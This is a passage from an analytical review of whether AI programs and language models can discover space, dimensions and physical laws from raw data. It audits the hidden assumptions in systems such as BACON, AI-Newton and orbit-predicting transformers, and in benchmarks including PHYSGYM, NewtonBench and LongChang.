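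To score the codes, the researchers found the linear formula that best converted them into the camera's true positions and measured the remaining error. The agent never had access to those positions. A linear formula also corrects any stretching, so codes in which a step forward was twice as long as an equal step sideways could still get a perfect score. The agent could know that two steps forward were equal without knowing how a step forward compared with a step sideways. Because its camera never turned, its movements could not show how the two compared, much as Poincaré said of the fixed retina.

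Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, gave their agent even less. It could tell whether two values were equal, but not which was larger or by how much, and it received no readings of its own posture. For example, if its sensor is a ring of twelve pixels facing outwards, turning the ring by one place gives each pixel its neighbour's previous value, so the agent can predict the new view by shifting every entry in its list by one. Godon and colleagues prove that these rearrangements combine in the same way as the actions that cause them. The agent can therefore work out, without making all twelve turns, that they would bring it back to the start. The proof covers only actions after which every pixel receives what some pixel received before. It doesn't cover an ordinary camera turning, because the camera loses part of its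 view at one edge and gains something new at the other.

### What the agents begin with

Several of these papers describe their agents as naive or as having no a priori knowledge. None of the agents starts with a model of its body or of space, but all of them depend on the world meeting certain conditions.

| Work | What has to be true of the agent and its world | What the experimenters supplied |
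|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | nearby pixels have similar values | many varied images with the same shuffling |
| Pierce and Kuipers | motor signals mostly have smooth effects | a robot with range sensors |
| Philipona and colleagues | smooth effects; sensors that register every change in the environment | phases with a still body or a still environment; the interpretation of "six" |
| Terekhov and O'Regan | different places look different; scenes often shift as a whole | thresholds for a match |
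| Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz | small movements cause small changes in sensation | the timing of the room's movements; the comparison with true positions |
| Godon and colleagues | reversible, repeatable actions; pixels that respond alike | surroundings that stay still during each action |

The need for still surroundings looks like the most serious limitation, because an agent can hold its own body still but not the rest of the world. It could partly check for changes by making a movement and then reversing it. If its original sensations return, the surroundings have probably not changed. Repeatable actions may be harder to achieve outside a simulation. Terekhov and O'Regan concede that their method would need improvement for an agent with legs, because the same leg movement can leave the body in many places.

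The conditions in the middle column are structural assumptions, not knowledge of our world in particular. None of them specifies three dimensions, and all of them could be true in a four-dimensional world. This counts against the view that a machine could get three-dimensional space only from people who already have the concept. It gives much less support to the claim about the webcam. Laflaquière and colleagues' program made 1,000 observations for each of its three counts, and half of the method consists of moving, which the webcam cannot do. The rank test on tracked points doesn't require the observer to move, but someone must match the points first.

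### Space or something like it

One of Terekhov and O'Regan's agents senses only sound and cannot move. It has a single hair cell that vibrates most strongly at one pitch, and it can change that pitch by stiffening the cell. It scans a chord by running through its range of pitches, just as the other agent scans a scene by sliding its light sensor. When someone plays the same chord at a higher pitch, the agent finds that one list of pairs accounts for the change, and that the same list works for other chords. It comes to treat transpositions as displacements and the musical scale as an unchanging medium. Terekhov and O'Regan call this a false notion of space.

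One could also say that the agent has made no mistake. Pitches do form a line, and chords do shift along it without changing their internal pattern. The only error would be to call the line space, and the agent doesn't label it. Terekhov and O'Regan draw a bolder conclusion, that physical space might have more dimensions than we perceive or might not exist. Their example supports only the more modest point that an agent could have all this structure without a physical space behind it. Newman's objection, that structure alone does not determine what has the structure, applies here too.

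Whether the agents have a concept of space depends on what counts as having one. The rat's program only found six directions of movement and did nothing further with them. The agent with the sliding retina applied what it had learned to new shapes and new routes, and on Poincaré's account the idea of space may not involve much more than that. But most people also think of space as containing many things besides themselves. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network represents only the position of the agent's own sensor, and they leave the positions of external objects for later work. Philipona and colleagues likewise describe extracting objects from the data as their ultimate goal. A law of gravity relates the distance between two bodies to how they move, so a machine with only these agents' abilities would still have to identify the bodies before it could derive such a law.

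## Programs said to discover physical laws without prior knowledge

Programs that search for physical laws usually start after that step. Someone has already identified the bodies, measured them and put the results in a table. Researchers have nevertheless described several such programs as working without prior knowledge of physics. To check a claim of this kind, one can make an inventory of what people supplied:

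1. Inputs and coordinates: which quantities the program receives, and who chose them.
2. Operations: how the program may combine those quantities.
3. Scoring rule: what makes one formula count as better than another.
4. Experiments: which systems the program observes, and which complications someone kept out.
5. Interpretation: who decides that an output is a law, and which law it is.

For each item, it helps to ask whether designers in a world with different physics would have supplied the same thing.

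### BACON and the choice of data

BACON, a program that the AI researcher Pat Langley began in the 1970s, looked for simple formulas in tables of measurements. According to *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015), it rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law, among others. It also rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit, and needed only three rules to do so. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law.

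| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies it by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

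BACON's rules contain no astronomy. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the same rules would have found that D²/P was constant and stopped one column earlier. The prior knowledge is in the first two columns of the table, which list each planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P). Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, complained that much AI research skipped perception by starting with hand-coded representations, and BACON was one of their examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, and at one point tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting regular solids inside one another. Astronomers also have to infer distances from the Sun from the directions in which they see the planets, so whoever prepared the table had already adopted Copernicus's view of the solar system.

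The data given to a program can already contain a physical law. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that their program retraced the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation. They gave it the masses of pairs of bodies, the distance R between them, the orbital period T and the force F. Nobody can measure the force on a planet directly, so they calculated it from the planet's motion with Newton's second law. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit, that law gives F = 4π²mR/T², which is also the first formula their program found. The program did find Kepler's third law in the data, and combining the two formulas gives an inverse-square force.

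Xia and Zhang correctly point out that calculating the force did not require the law of gravitation, but the masses are also a problem. Astronomers generally work out the masses of binary stars by applying Newton's law to their orbits, so the table may have depended on the law the program was supposed to discover.

### A scoring rule that contained mechanics

Schmidt and Lipson (2009) recorded the motion of pendulums and of masses on springs for *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. Their program then generated formulas, repeatedly keeping and recombining the ones that scored best. They reported that it found Hamiltonians and Lagrangians "without any prior knowledge about physics". A Hamiltonian is usually the formula for a system's total energy, and a Lagrangian is usually its kinetic energy minus its potential energy.

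Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the scoring rule. For a candidate formula f and two variables x and y, the rule compares the measured ratio dx/dy with a ratio calculated from f. For systems with more than two variables, the published version of the calculated ratio is

(f_y + f_x · dx/dy) / (f_x + f_y · dy/dx),

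where f_x and f_y are the rates at which f changes with x alone and with y alone. The top line equals dx/dy times the bottom line, so the result is always dx/dy, whatever f is. Every formula would get a perfect score.

Since the program did find sensible formulas, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used a different rule, and they try to reconstruct it. For a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, their version rewards formulas for which

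v · f_x + a · f_v

is close to zero. In a system with one position and one velocity, this only requires f to stay constant as the system moves, which is a fairly general bias.

With more variables, the rule is more demanding. Suppose a spring connects two balls of mass 1. Their total momentum, v₁ + v₂, stays constant but fails the test, because the expression for the first ball equals that ball's acceleration, which is not zero while the spring is stretched. Total energy passes because Hamilton's equations, a general formulation of mechanics, make the terms cancel for each ball separately. With a minus sign instead of a plus, the rule amounts to Newton's second law for many systems, but not for a double pendulum. That would explain why the program found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

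Hillar and Sommer conclude that the scoring rule contained laws of physics. If their reconstruction is right, the rule contained the general form of mechanics but no particular force, since it would also work with inverse-cube gravity. Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to an earlier version of their comment, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009).

SforSingularity (2009) soon brought the program into the argument about the webcam in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*. The LessWrong post presented it as the trial Pearson had asked for in the comments under *That Alien Message*. The commenter SilasBarta replied that people can get such results by giving a machine "89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis" and then act surprised when it finds the last one.

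SilasBarta cited as evidence that people had reduced the visible scene to a few variables, chosen heavy parts and short recordings so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for constants. SilasBarta accepted that one could fairly tell any machine to look for constants, but thought this rule rarely helps in situations that nobody has selected for it.

SforSingularity replied that a person would need years to find the same formulas by hand from the same numbers, and predicted that the program would also cope with air resistance if given the energy of the surrounding air. SilasBarta objected that someone would first have to realise that the air's temperature was relevant. Yudkowsky sided with SilasBarta and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". That is about right as a judgment on whether the work supports the webcam claim, though it seems harsh on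 the program, which quickly searched a very large space of formulas.

People also had to interpret the results. In an article reproduced on downes.ca, Lipson said that a scientist still had to look at the program's output and recognise that it was interesting.

### Finding coordinates in distorted video

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, tried to automate the choice of what to measure, which BACON's designers had made by hand. Their program received simulated video of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background, with no instruction to measure the rocket's position. One neural network compressed each frame into a few numbers, another rebuilt the frame from them, and a third predicted the next frame's numbers from those of the previous two frames.

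Accurate reconstruction and prediction are not enough to produce useful coordinates. If one set of numbers allows both perfectly, so does any scrambled version of it, provided the networks learn to unscramble it. Training tends to find a scrambled version because there are far more of them. Udrescu and Tegmark call this the Alexander principle, after a child who complied with requests in the most complicated way the instructions allowed. They therefore penalised complicated prediction rules. The main penalty favours linear rules, which calculate the next position as a weighted sum of earlier positions, sometimes plus a constant. Under steady gravity, for example, the next position is twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a constant.

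Because the program preferred coordinates that made the motion simplest, it recovered unwarped coordinates from 3,000 warped frames of a rocket in a magnetic field. It also learned to ignore up to ten smaller rockets added at random. The designers let it use five numbers per frame because a network with only two tended to get stuck with a folded map of the rocket's positions. Two independent patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the five numbers, which matches the two dimensions of the rocket's motion across the picture.

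A separate program turned the coordinates into equations. It found the laws that had generated all five kinds of motion: no force, steady gravity, a magnetic field, an ordinary spring-like force and one that grows with the cube of the distance, although one numerical factor in the last law was slightly off. As with the webcam's apple, the pictures did not determine the scale. The program measured lengths in a unit five times as large, so the strength of gravity came out as 1 instead of 5.

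This is an advance on receiving a table of positions, and the program contained none of the five force laws. But four of the five motions follow exactly linear rules, so the main penalty suited the test very well. For the fifth, Udrescu and Tegmark tried 14 penalty strengths and used one that simplified the rule without making it noticeably less accurate. They explain in a footnote that they used two earlier frames because the laws of physics are second-order, meaning that they determine an object's acceleration from its position and velocity, and add that the method works with any other number of frames. Their equation finder also searched specifically for acceleration formulas.

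The experiments were also simple, with one object moving across the picture and never towards or away from the camera. For each law, the program received 100 to 150 flights from random starting points, at least a thousand times as many frames as in the webcam argument. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) likewise searches video for both the variables and the law, and builds its laws from a library of candidate functions such as polynomials and trigonometric terms.

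### An audit of AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a program that finds Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation in noisy data "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". The paper and its supplement describe in detail what the designers gave the program.

| Item | What the designers supplied | What they left to the program |
|---|---|---|
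| Inputs and coordinates | balls, springs and slopes as types of object; three coordinates for each ball; distances between balls; lengths of springs; a clock; the tilt of each slope | mass, the stiffness of springs, energy, the strength of gravity |
| Operations | arithmetic, whole-number powers, derivatives, sums over objects, gradients adapted to slopes, a template for permanent properties | which expressions to build |
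| Scoring rule | tests for whether an expression is constant or zero; a preference for simpler laws; rewards for new findings | which quantities pass |
| Experiments | 46 simulated experiments with collisions, springs, slopes and orbits | the order in which to study them |
| Interpretation | people who recognise the results as energy or Newton's second law | whether two of its own definitions agree |

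In each trial, the program picks an experiment and a few of the concepts it already has, then searches for combinations of them that stay constant or equal zero. It discards any relation that follows from simpler ones and turns some of the rest into new concepts and general laws. A time limit on each trial keeps the program to simple experiments at first, and the limit rises when the program stops finding anything new.

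Some concepts follow quickly from the inputs, such as velocity, which is the derivative of position with respect to time. Mass needs the template for permanent properties, which the designers call "Intrinsic". With this template, the program measures some expression in one experiment and then treats the result as a fixed property of that object in every other experiment. For example, it can hang a ball from a standard spring and define the ball's mass as the distance the spring stretches. Nobody told the program to use that distance, but the template already contained the idea that an object has permanent numerical properties that stay the same across collisions, slopes and orbits.

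The program arrives at conservation of energy by adding terms to a law when it fails. When balls collide elastically, the sum of their mv² is the same before and after. When a ball is attached to a spring, mv² varies, so the program looks for a simple term that makes the total constant again. For a spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x, that term is kx². The total, mv² + kx², is twice the textbook energy, a difference that Fang and colleagues note. Further terms cover gravity near the ground and between celestial bodies. This method is general and could work in many worlds. It works especially well here because the only forces in the 46 experiments come from springs and gravity, so friction never turns energy into heat.

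Some of the mechanics of slopes was built into one of the program's operations, the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of an expression's steepest increase. For a ball on a slope, the designers defined the gradient so that it always points along the surface. Applied to the ball's gravitational energy, it gives the part of the gravitational force that acts along the slope. Only this part affects the ball's motion on a frictionless slope, because the surface cancels the part that pushes into it.

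In runs of up to 1,200 trials, the program found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The concept count probably includes some repetition, because the program does not represent vectors and handles velocity along each of the three directions separately. The laws covered all 46 experiments, including systems of four balls and four springs. The order of discovery varied between runs, and the program still found the important laws when some experiments were removed at random. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one carefully chosen experiment, although the remaining experiments were equally tidy.

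Fang and colleagues mention only briefly what may be the program's most interesting discovery, that two definitions of mass agree. The program can define mass by how far a hanging ball stretches a spring, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, or by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which measures how strongly the ball resists acceleration. It found that the two definitions gave the same numbers and kept only one. It would presumably have kept both in a simulated world where they differed, so it learned this from the data. The agreement is also why all bodies fall at the same rate, the fact Einstein started from in developing general relativity.

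The description "without prior physical knowledge" is fair for the force laws. If gravity had followed an inverse-cube law, the same program would probably have found the right formula, because the corresponding energy is also a short expression in the distance between two bodies. A force that depended on the distance to the power of 2.3 would have been harder to find, since the program can raise quantities only to whole-number powers.

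The description is not fair when applied to space, time and objects. The program has three coordinates built in for each ball, so it cannot discover how many dimensions space has, that the world contains balls, or that a ball in one reading is the same ball in the next. In the webcam argument, the machine has to work these things out itself.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

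AI-Newton outputs its laws as formulas, but a neural network that predicts planets' positions does not, so testing whether its predictions rely on a law takes a different method. Accurate predictions are not enough to show this, because Kepler could predict the planets' positions well from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes with a force.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The network received the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction accounts for, with 1 for a perfect prediction.)

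They then applied a test they call an inductive bias probe. The tester begins by naming a world model, which specifies the facts about a situation that matter, known as its state. A simpler example from the same paper is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe has four steps:

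1. Label each position 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train a copy of the network on a small number of sequences with these labels.
3. Record how the copy labels new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, many times.

A network that extrapolates by position should always give the two example sequences the same label, and should fairly often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. Before this training, every network had learned to predict legal moves on the line every time. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

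The networks may have learned a coarser state that is good enough for their original task. In the board game Othello, different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the output depended only on this state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

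The researchers also trained the network to predict forces. They gave it the correct force vectors at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a formula-finding program to fit a formula to its predictions in each of five separate samples. The five formulas were all different, and all were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true states, it found the correct law every time.

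The comparison was not quite equal, because the comparison model received each planet's mass, while the transformer had no way to work it out from the orbit. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but in these simulations a light planet and a heavy one could follow exactly the same path, because the sun hardly moved and the planets did not affect one another.

Two other results suggest that this does not explain the failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removed the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the ratio of their masses. That transformer did no better, and its formula made the force fall off exponentially with distance.

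The result shows that a network can predict very accurately without a bias towards Newton's laws, but not what it uses instead. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to specify a world model before the probe can check for it, so someone who had never heard of Newton's laws could not have designed this test.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the transformer lacked three simple biases: smoothness, stability and temporal locality.

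Smoothness concerns how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network started with an unrelated random code for every bin, so nothing indicated that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear formula for converting the trained network's codes back into coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a poor map of space would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces. In their experiments with simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

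One solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This makes its predictions unstable, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next and small errors build up. The predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding small random errors to the positions during training taught the network to correct for them, and it then predicted orbits better than the version that used bins.

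The network still did not learn forces accurately. To find out what it had learned, Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to a chosen quantity. They varied the context, meaning the number of past positions the network could use.

| Context | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
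| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given a hundred positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the network given two seemed to calculate a force. The contrast is clear, but an R² of 0.9 means that each network also contained a good deal of information about the other description.

Part of the result for two positions may follow from the task itself. As with the falling apple, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is roughly proportional to the acceleration. If a network predicts the next position accurately and still holds the current and previous ones, the components of the force can therefore be read from it as a weighted sum of the three. This would not explain why the probe also found the overall strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions.

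Liu and colleagues describe their biases as simple and general, but they also explain that they tried a context of two because Newtonian mechanics is second-order. In a world with third-order laws, where the next position depended on the last three, the same reasoning would have led them to try three. The preference for a short memory is general because it would be useful in any world where the recent past is enough to determine what happens next, but the choice of two depends on a fact about our mechanics. Many other possible worlds share this fact, including ones with inverse-cube gravity, so the choice is a structural assumption, like convolution, and is much weaker than knowledge of the law of gravity.

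Two positions were also enough only because all the planets in Liu and colleagues' simulation orbited the same sun. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, which determine its future path around a known sun. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' data varied in mass by a factor of ten, so a network would need at least a third position to estimate the planet's acceleration, and from that the sun's mass.

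A learner might be able to find the right number of positions itself by using the shortest context that still allows accurate predictions. With one sun and exact measurements, two positions are enough, but one is not, because planets can pass through the same point at different speeds. But this requires a definite preference for short contexts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the network with a hundred positions made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors, so a learner that optimized only for accuracy would have kept fitting ellipses.

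Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope better with situations unlike any in its training, but linear probes cannot show whether it would. Vafa and colleagues had avoided such probes because they can read a quantity from a network that does not use it. Applying their inductive bias probe to the network with two positions could show whether that network extrapolates by Newton's laws when it learns a new task.

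The linear probes also depended on people who knew what to look for. Liu and colleagues searched for forces and for the dimensions of ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already discovered that these matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network never outputs an equation, and they suggest adding a second program that would search the network's internal values for simple relationships and write them out as laws. The second program's designers would again have to choose the operations and the scoring rule.

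## Language models in worlds with changed or withheld physics

A large language model can easily write a law as an equation, but its training data includes physics textbooks. If it is given a table of planetary positions and answers with the inverse-square law, it may have worked the law out from the data, or it may have recognised a familiar problem and recited the answer. Researchers have tried to prevent recitation by hiding the words that make a problem recognisable, by changing the law so that the remembered answer is wrong, and by training a model only on text written before anyone discovered the law.

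### Hiding the words

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, turned 97 physics problems into black boxes. Each one hides a formula that relates a target quantity to several others. The model picks values for the inputs, sees the output, and can run up to 100 such experiments before it has to give the formula. The researchers ran every problem at four levels of information:

1. The model gets the full text of the problem, a description of each variable and the usual symbols, such as m for mass.
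2. The words "Unknown context" replace the text of the problem.
3. The descriptions of the variables also become meaningless, but the symbols stay.
4. The symbols become var_1, var_2 and so on.

The table shows the percentage of problems that three models solved in 2025.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
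| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

The two stronger models lost more than half of their successes between the first level and the last. When Gemini succeeded, it needed about 21 experiments at level 4, compared with 11 at level 1. The drop in successes doesn't measure recitation alone, because at level 1 a model can in principle deduce the formula from the text and known physics without running any experiments. The level 4 scores are more informative because they show how often a model found the formula with almost no text to help it.

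In one problem, light pushes a mirror along at close to the speed of light. The mirror's final speed depends on 2E/mc², where E is the light's energy, m is the mirror's mass and c is the speed of light. At level 2, Gemini tried energies so small for the mirror's mass that the speed never seemed to change, and it kept proposing that the final speed equals the initial one. For a one-kilogram mirror and 1,000 joules of light, 2E/mc² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A clear effect would take something like 10¹⁶ joules. No model solved this problem except at level 1, where the text made it obvious that relativity was involved. Someone who doesn't already suspect relativity has little reason to look where its effects are visible, and the machine with the webcam has the same problem.

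Words can also hinder the models. Gemini and o4-mini solved one problem only at levels 3 and 4. In another, the models had to find the electric charge at a distance r from the centre of a disc, which is 2ε₀E₀a/√(a² − r²). Every model failed at level 3, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it at level 4 with only 14 observations. Chen and colleagues suspect that the familiar symbols biased the models towards formulas that multiply ε₀E₀ by some function of a/r. But the correct formula also has that form, so this bias should have helped. A more likely cause is the size of the constant ε₀, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹² in our world. Gemini used this real value at level 2. If the models also used it at level 3, every output would have been so small that a wrong formula would seem to fit almost perfectly, and two of the wrong formulas did have mean squared errors below 10⁻¹⁷.

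Even at level 4, the model knows that one equation links a short list of measured quantities, and it can guess that the equation comes from physics. Some equations are also recognisable without their names, as the puzzle Sokoban was in the planning tests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick which of two candidates reinterpreted existing theory. Across five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented, its accuracy fell from 87% to 48% when the researchers renamed everything, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On relativity, however, it was right all 12 times with or without the names, because the theory is recognisable from the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2).

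### Changing the laws

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered known laws from 12 areas of physics to make 324 tasks in which remembering the real law gives the wrong answer. In one example, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) quotes, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. According to Papernotes' summary of the work, also titled *NewtonBench*, the best model in 2025 was GPT-5, which found 75.9% of the laws overall and 40.3% of those embedded in complex systems. Zheng and colleagues also found that small measurement errors greatly reduced performance, and that access to a code interpreter could make the stronger models worse, because they settled too early for a formula that fitted fairly well.

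The change is often small, though. A model that expects gravity to depend on two masses and a power of the distance only has to find the power. If the force falls by a factor of 2.83 when the distance doubles, the exponent is 1.5, and two exact measurements are enough. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, criticise NewtonBench for preserving the general form of the laws in this way. (They also give a lower figure, roughly 30%, for leading models on its complex tasks.)

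Their own benchmark has 22 simulated worlds that differ more from ours. Some contain invisible particles, a force that periodically reverses, or a steady drift in one direction. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model releases test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes a world if the program's error is below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' paths and a second language model, following a rubric that experts wrote, gives the explanation at least nine out of ten. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five.

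Many of these worlds use ideas from the physics literature. One has a force that Hideki Yukawa proposed in the 1930s, and others include the nineteenth-century ether or the expansion of the universe. When Claude Opus 4.7 solved a two-dimensional world where gravity is inversely proportional to distance, it called the force the two-dimensional analogue of Newtonian gravity and started its fit from 1/(2π), the constant in the textbook theory. This is good physics, but a model that had never read any physics could not have used that shortcut.

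The world most relevant to the webcam argument is also flat, except for a small extra dimension. Close to a source, the force weakens with the square of the distance, as it would in three dimensions. Much further away, it weakens only in proportion to the distance, as it would in two. A reasoner that knew how the force law depends on the number of dimensions could discover the extra one from the motion of particles. The models' training data certainly covered this relationship, but even the strongest models failed to solve this world.

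A model can have read about an idea and still not think of it when it is needed. Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 runs in which it or GPT-5.5 had predicted the motion badly. In 15, the main problem was that the model never considered the right kind of law, and in three it stopped experimenting too soon. Most of the rest came from numerical errors, faulty code or poorly chosen experiments. These counts are rough, since a second classification of the same runs put only eight in the first category. In the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed hidden sources in any run, though both must have read a great deal about dark matter. In Perfors's terms, the idea was in their latent hypothesis space but never reached the explicit one.

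Newer work suggests that many failures have more to do with handling evidence than with missing physics. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) made models keep a running record of their hypotheses and the observations for and against each. In November 2026 they reported results for three models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without giving the models any new physics, the method improved accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative and cut prediction error on DiscoverPhysics by up to 94.1%. A smaller Gemini model's most common failure on NewtonBench was making a claim that its own data didn't support. In about a quarter of its failures, the model noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

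### Exploring without being told what to look for

In all of these benchmarks, the model is told that there is a law to find, which is a large hint, as in Yudkowsky's example of recovering Pythagoras's theorem. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026). Their system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated glass room with balls, boxes and coloured tiles and tells it to "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw, hold and move things, wait, and build its own apparatus, such as a pendulum.

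One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics. Each of the other 14 has one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, red balls attracting each other, or balls swapping colours when they touch.

Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged each report on correctness and evidence. A correct report had to identify the altered law, the objects it affects and the conditions under which it operates. The recorded experiments also had to justify every claim to the degree of certainty the report stated. A report counted as a discovery only if it passed both tests. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 models.

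| Model | Discovery (%) | Law correct (%) | Evidence adequate (%) | Reports rejected in the ordinary scene (of 3) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 16.7 | 19.0 | 97.6 | 0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 3 | 91.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 3 | 83.9 |
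| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1 | 85.2 |

Of the six models, only GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries. The percentages fit three runs in each of the 14 altered scenes, so its 16.7% would be seven discoveries in 42 runs.

The gap between GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the first column suggests. Claude Opus 5 named the law correctly in seven runs and GPT-6-Astra in eight, but none of Claude's reports passed the test of evidence. A single unjustified claim fails a report, which puts a model that makes many claims at a disadvantage. OpenAI also made both the judge and the only successful model, so it would be useful to repeat the scoring with a different judge.

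GPT-6-Astra's answers were usually well supported but incomplete. In one report it established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Some of its experiments were very well chosen. When a red ball and a blue one collided twice, each changed colour the first time and changed back the second. The balls could have been swapping colours, or each could have been flipping between red and blue at every collision, whatever the other ball's colour. GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

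In another scene, a force drives the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the model pushes or throws anything. GPT-6-Astra was preparing a collision test when the red ball started moving by itself. The model postponed the test, measured the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

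The ordinary scene tests for false alarms, because without it a model that reported strange laws everywhere would seem better at detecting them than it was. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this scene (36.1%) because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, inferred that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push, but the ball was already moving before each push.

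Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6-Astra that its task was to find laws and that the physics might be altered, and gave it one clue about each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs), and it used fewer turns. The five extra discoveries could be partly luck, and it isn't clear which of the three pieces of information helped, because the model received them all together.

Giving up too early can't be the whole reason the models failed, because GLM-5.3 used over 90 turns and discovered nothing. Wrong priors remain a possible cause. Other models did stop early. GPT-6-Astra stopped before the limit in every run, and when the researchers raised the limit to 500 turns, it still stopped after about 41 and did no better. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged only 11 turns.

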